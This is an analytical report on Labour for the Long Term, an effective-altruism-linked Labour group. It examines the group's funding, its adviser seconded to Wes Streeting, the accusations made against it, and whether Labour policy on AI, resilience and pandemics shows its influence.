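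LLT could have ended the argument by publishing a list of its larger donors. People who give a few thousand pounds to a political cause may reasonably not want journalists calling them. But LLT was paying for an adviser to a possible future health secretary, so Labour members had a fair claim to know whose money it was.

### Is it a front group?

Jones and Klemperer wrote that when people closely tied to one organisation set up another to advance the first one's causes in a setting that might be hostile, "we would tend to call this a front group".

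LLT fits part of this description. Its organisers had close ties to EA, and its causes overlapped with EA's. It is less clear that Labour was hostile, since a shadow minister spoke at the launch. It is also hard to name the organisation that LLT would be a front for, because EA is a loose movement with several funders and institutions. The description also covers a lot of ordinary politics. It would mostly fit Greenpeace members who started a Labour environment group because they thought the party would listen more readily to its own members than to Greenpeace.

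People usually object to front groups because of concealment, and LLT's record on that is mixed. Its name clearly alludes to longtermism, and an EA organiser advertised its launch on a public forum. But its founding article didn't mention EA, so a Labour member who read it would not have learned that most of the group's advisers came from that movement. That is a reasonable complaint whether or not "front group" is the right label.

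The comparison with Labour's banned Trotskyist groups is weaker. Jones and Klemperer raised it because EAs, like members of those groups, give up a share of their income and may enter the party to change its policy. But members of a Trotskyist group pay dues to the organisation, which uses them to build itself and expects members to follow its line, while people who take the EA pledge choose which charities to support. The EAs whom Jones and Klemperer interviewed rejected the comparison and pointed out that Labour EAs tend towards the centre or right of the party. That answers the charge of Trotskyism, but centrists could also be entryists, because entryism depends on how people organise. The closest thing to evidence of entryism is the treasurer's group of Labour EAs, though coordinating an informal group is very different from imposing party discipline.

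A better objection, made by Jones and Klemperer, is that Labour is a democratic party, whereas influence in EA increasingly depends on how much money a person brings. Kemp called the movement largely "a form of long-range regulatory capture", in which billionaires fund the academics who best amplify their ideas and then help to carry those ideas into public institutions. This describes EA's large foundations better than it describes what is known about LLT. The donors' names still matter, because Kemp's criticism would have little relevance to LLT if they were two dozen party members on ordinary salaries, but a lot if one rich donor supplied most of the money.

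### Do long-term risks crowd out poverty?

Kersley feared that a politician who thinks future AI is a bigger threat than poverty will act on AI first. He also doubted that EA's favourite causes produce much, because it is hard to show that anyone has prevented something that has never happened. He pointed to Open Philanthropy's spending of $234 million on growing the EA community, against $141.5 million on pandemic preparedness. (He called the second figure less than half of the first, but it is about 60%.)

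Tiratelli reported that nearly half of the same funder's $2.3 billion in grants had gone to global health and development, compared with $280 million for what he called AI ethics. So at the movement's biggest funder, longtermism had not displaced help for poor people alive today, even though he described EA as having turned away from them.

In LLT's case the sums were small. Its largest request, £1.4 billion a year for pandemic preparedness, was a little over 0.1% of British public spending. LLT wanted to take it from research budgets rather than from benefits, so other scientists would have been the most likely to lose money. Attention is scarcer than money, and time an adviser spends on a hypothetical virus is time away from problems such as waiting lists. But no one has shown that a Labour politician neglected poverty because of LLT.

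Tiratelli complained that EA keeps being drawn to neoliberal policies. He thought street votes were based on a misreading of the housing crisis, which he blamed on a shortage of low-cost social housing. This is a fair criticism of that campaign, but it doesn't fit LLT's later proposals, such as subsidised computing for unions and more powers for the equality watchdog. Aveek Bhattacharya of the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, told him that EAs would be receptive to left-wing ideas.

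The crowding-out argument also assumes that long-term risks mainly threaten people in the future. Covid killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, and as LLT argued, the poorest suffered most. Better ventilation and faster vaccine trials would protect people within a few years if another pandemic came. An algorithm that wrongly stops someone's benefits harms them immediately. Someone who gave no weight to future generations could support most of LLT's programme for these reasons.

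LLT's critics largely accepted this. Jones and Klemperer praised the briefings and wanted more time and money spent on pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Kemp told them that EA's health work had done immense good and that the movement had started important conversations about catastrophic risk. He thought it could be a force for good in Labour if it became more democratic and open, and less dependent on billionaires.

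## Which politicians has it worked with, and has Labour policy moved its way?

LLT's best-documented link is with Wes Streeting, who was shadow health secretary when the group gave him a policy adviser in August 2022. Several other politicians LLT dealt with later became ministers. The Labour government has done some of what LLT wanted, but there is no good evidence that LLT was the reason.

### Wes Streeting's adviser

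Streeting registered the adviser on 22 August 2022, a month before LLT's launch. He valued the support at £2,500 a month for two days a week, or £30,000 for the year to 3 August 2023. A later entry confusingly gives a value of only £7,500 for August 2022 to November 2023.

Earlier editions of the register, kept by TheyWorkForYou, clear this up. In August 2023 Streeting registered a six-month extension worth £15,000, due to end in February 2024. In December he changed the entry to three months and £7,500, ending on 3 November 2023. The edition of 8 January 2024 gives August 2023 as the start of the extension, so the 2022 start date in other editions is probably a clerical error. In all, LLT provided the adviser for fifteen months at a cost of £37,500. The register doesn't explain why the extension was shorter than planned.

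When the extension first appeared, LLT was described as a "members association", whereas in other editions it is described as an unincorporated association. MPs supply these descriptions themselves, so they don't establish LLT's legal status.

Very little is known about what the adviser did. The register gives a job title but no name or subject. The MPs in openDemocracy's article gave it no comment on whether staff funded by LLT would have a role in policy. An adviser to a shadow health secretary could have worked on pandemics, but could also have spent two days a week on waiting lists. It is also unclear whether LLT chose the adviser, which would have given it a colleague in Streeting's office, or Streeting did, which would make LLT more like an ordinary donor.

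Other donors also paid for his staff. A company controlled by Peter Hearn, who also owns a recruitment business, gave £34,425 in 2022 and £35,475 in 2023. John Armitage gave £15,000 in each of those years and much more in December 2023.

### Staff lent to other shadow ministers

Shadow ministers have no civil servants, and before the 2024 election many relied on outside groups for staff. Labour Together, which had helped Keir Starmer win the leadership, was probably the biggest provider. Eaton reported in *What does Labour Together want?*, a 2024 New Statesman article, that the group funded staff for nine shadow cabinet ministers. He named eight, including Rachel Reeves, Yvette Cooper and David Lammy. The ninth may have been Angela Rayner, then deputy leader, whose register entry on TheyWorkForYou includes a Labour Together staff member. The group also gave Reeves research and writing worth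 £6,781.80 in spring 2023, according to Parallel Parliament.

Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, had staff on secondment from Public Digital, a consultancy, and Faculty AI, a British AI company, according to TheyWorkForYou.

| Lender | Shadow minister | Period | Time | Declared value | Rough cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLT | Streeting | Aug 2022 to Nov 2023 | 2 days a week | £37,500 | £290 |
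| Labour Together | Rayner | Jan to Jul 2024 | Unclear | £31,800 | £240 if full-time |
| Public Digital | Kyle | Jan to Jul 2024 | 4 days a week | £66,560 | £640 |
| Faculty AI | Kyle | May to Jun 2024 | 1 day a week | £36,000 | £4,000 |

The values are not directly comparable. Faculty probably declared what it would have charged a client, while LLT's figure looks more like a salary. Still, the arrangement for LLT's adviser was ordinary for the time. It stood out mainly for how long it lasted and because LLT wouldn't name the donors who paid for it.

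Faculty's secondee was also much closer to AI policy, researching it for the responsible shadow minister just before an election. Kyle declared nothing from LLT in the year before that election. Streeting is the only MP known to have declared support from the group.

### Supporters, meetings and later offices

LLT's website named three other frontbenchers as supporters: Anneliese Dodds, Alex Sobel and Fleur Anderson. Jones and Klemperer noticed that Streeting wasn't on the list. Tiratelli wrote in April 2023 that a number of frontbenchers had publicly endorsed the group. Anderson also spoke at its launch, but it is unclear what Dodds and Sobel did beyond being named as supporters.

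The pandemic briefing reached more politicians. In *The Next Pandemic Is Precedented*, Dalmia (2023) presented it as a joint release by Scientists for Labour and LLT, and asked readers to share it with their local Labour MP. Scientists for Labour says the briefing led to meetings with eight MPs, but doesn't say when they took place, what the MPs thought of the proposals or whether anyone from LLT attended.

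| Politician | Link | Position after the 2024 election, under Starmer |
|---|---|---|
| Wes Streeting | Adviser from LLT | Health secretary |
| Anneliese Dodds | Named supporter | Development minister and women and equalities minister; resigned February 2025 |
| Fleur Anderson | Named supporter | Junior Northern Ireland minister until September 2025 |
| Alex Sobel | Named supporter | Backbench MP |
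| Darren Jones | Meeting on the briefing | Chief secretary to the Treasury, then to the prime minister |
| Jonathan Reynolds | Meeting on the briefing | Business secretary, then chief whip |
| Hilary Benn | Meeting on the briefing | Northern Ireland secretary |
| Chi Onwurah | Meeting on the briefing | Chair of the Commons science and technology committee |
| Rosena Allin-Khan, Chris Evans, Fabian Hamilton | Meeting on the briefing | Backbench MPs |
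| Holly Lynch | Meeting on the briefing | Left Parliament at the election |

By November 2026 Streeting was defence secretary, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Wes Streeting*. Three years after the adviser left, that post gives him a say over great-power conflict, another of LLT's original priorities. Sobel and Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor as prime minister, both signed Mainstream's *Founding Statement*, which calls for a more democratic Labour Party. This political tie has no known connection with LLT.

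It is unclear whether LLT has met any minister since July 2024. Departments regularly publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, which should include any official meeting with LLT but would not include a chat at a party event. The UK government's *List of Ministers' Interests* (2026) is a weaker check because it leaves out some interests. The obvious place to look for contact with the party is the annual report of the National Policy Forum (2025), whose annex names the organisations that made submissions that year.

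### Telling influence from agreement

Governments often have their own reasons for doing what a campaign group wants. Street votes, for example, became law in October 2023 through a bill the Conservatives already had under way.

The case that LLT influenced Labour policy would be stronger if the group had proposed a policy first, if few others had been asking for it, or if a document credited LLT. No known party or government document does. Lobbyists often succeed by supporting someone else's idea, so LLT could have had influence without being first. But a small group needs better evidence that it made a difference when many others want the same policy.

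In some cases LLT was following Labour. The party's industrial strategy, published at about the time LLT launched, already promised to improve resilience to extreme risks with "low probability but high impact", as Dalmia and colleagues pointed out. It also promised to support companies that check AI systems for harms, and LLT built its AI submission around that promise. Quoting a party's own policy is a sensible way to lobby it, but it makes the party's later agreement poor evidence of influence.

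The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, *Change*, called for a focus on long-term strategy over the "short-term distractions that can animate Westminster". That sounds a lot like LLT's founding article, but politicians of every party complain about short-termism, so the similarity is weak evidence that LLT influenced the manifesto.

### AI

Labour's main promise on AI was to regulate the companies building the most powerful models. LLT isn't known to have asked for this. Lucy Powell, then shadow digital secretary, suggested in 2023 that government should license AI as it does medicines and nuclear power. Kyle took over the technology brief that September. By November he had promised rules for frontier developers on reporting, safety testing and security, according to the New Statesman (2023). In February 2024 he said Labour would replace the companies' voluntary agreement on testing with a legal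 duty to share their results. By June the promise of binding rules was in the manifesto.

Kyle had plenty of other encouragement. Rishi Sunak had just held an international summit on the dangers of frontier AI, and Labour wanted to look tougher than him. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, told the New Statesman that legislation was urgent.

Labour Together, which had far better access than LLT, focused more on the present. Its director of technology policy, Kirsty Innes, praised Labour for improving lives now rather than worrying about "what might happen in 50 years' time". The group's polling had found that people worried mainly about misinformation, job losses and surveillance at work. LLT's AI submission dealt with similar problems, but Innes was rejecting the long-term focus that LLT is named for.

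The promise then stalled. The King's Speech of July 2024 said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but didn't name a bill. That November, Kyle said he would legislate in the coming year. Ministers delayed the bill and hadn't published it by the end of 2025, by which time Kyle had moved to the business department. By August 2026 Burnham was prime minister, and the Labour Party's policy forum was looking forward to working with him. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether he will keep the promise.

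Of LLT's requests, the compute fund comes closest to matching Labour policy. The AI Research Resource gives researchers time on publicly funded supercomputers, although LLT had hoped for something designed for unions in particular. The Conservatives announced the resource in March 2023, the month of LLT's submission, after a review they had commissioned the year before. Labour shelved £500 million of funding for it in August 2024, then promised in January 2025 to expand it twentyfold by 2030. If Labour had been following LLT's advice, it probably wouldn't have started by cutting the money. The expansion came from a plan by the technology investor Matt Clifford.

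Labour has done less on compulsory impact assessments. In 2024 the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones introduced a bill to require them when public bodies use automated systems to make decisions, but the government didn't back it.

### Resilience

The government's Resilience Action Plan, published in July 2025, is closer to LLT's requests than the government's AI policy is. One of the plan's three objectives was to help the whole of society prepare for emergencies, and LLT's first complaint about the Conservative framework had been that it lacked a whole-of-society approach. Ministers also published an analysis of 26 long-running risks, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. Earlier that year they had promised a map of where vulnerable people live, which is close to the social vulnerability index LLT wanted.

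Most of this was under way before LLT wrote its submission. The Conservative framework of December 2022 had already called resilience a "whole of society" endeavour, so LLT was in effect complaining that ministers weren't acting on it. The framework also promised more work on long-running risks and on measuring vulnerability. LLT wanted "the" Social Vulnerability Index developed immediately, and that wording suggests it was trying to speed up an existing plan.

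The national resilience academy is a similar case. The Conservatives had promised it, and LLT asked only that it be outside London. That request was easy to meet, because the academy, which opened in 2025, succeeded a training college that had been in North Yorkshire for decades.

Others had made the larger arguments earlier. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published *Future Proof*, co-written by Toby Ord. *Future Proof* recommended the "three lines of defence" model and keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, both of which LLT later took up. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee urged the government to look further ahead and to take unlikely but severe risks more seriously.

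That think tank is a more likely route for effective altruist ideas into government. Two former civil servants founded it, and Tiratelli reported that it received more than £2 million a year, much of it from Jaan Tallinn and the American writer Sam Harris. LLT may have helped make these ideas familiar inside Labour, but ministers could have got them from the think tank, the Lords or their own officials.

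### Pandemics

The link with Streeting matters most here, because from July 2024 he ran the department responsible for preparing the health service for a pandemic. But the Covid Inquiry was also pressing him to act. Its first report, published two weeks after the election, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and called for a new approach to assessing risk and a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

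Ministers responded to the inquiry in January 2025. They promised a full national exercise, which took place that autumn, and a new pandemic preparedness strategy, which followed in 2026. They would have had to respond whether or not LLT existed.

LLT's most distinctive requests made less progress. The 2024 manifesto did not include a national objective of being the best prepared country in the world or a fixed share of GDP for pandemic research. Labour did promise ten-year budgets for research bodies, which could help with LLT's worry that funding dries up between epidemics. But the budgets cover research in general, and Kyle presented them as a way to attract private investment.

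In June 2023 the Conservative government published a biological security strategy and put existing spending in the area at about £1.5 billion a year, slightly more than the £1.4 billion LLT had requested three months earlier. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the government's included work such as controlling animal diseases and LLT's was mostly for new research. But the government was already spending heavily on biosecurity, so LLT didn't have to put it on the agenda.

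LLT was not alone in wanting more. Its briefing drew on the G7's 100 Days Mission, a plan from Britain's 2021 presidency to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of a new threat. In 2025 Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague argued for biosecurity in the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose*. The institute also had access to the relevant people, and in October 2023 it paid for Streeting and Kyle to attend a short programme on science and technology policy in Brussels.

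The adviser could have made a difference that these documents don't record. Fifteen months is long enough to interest a busy politician in a subject, and Streeting may have arrived at the health department knowing more about pandemics than he would have otherwise. To find out, someone would need the adviser's briefing notes, or an account from Streeting or his staff.
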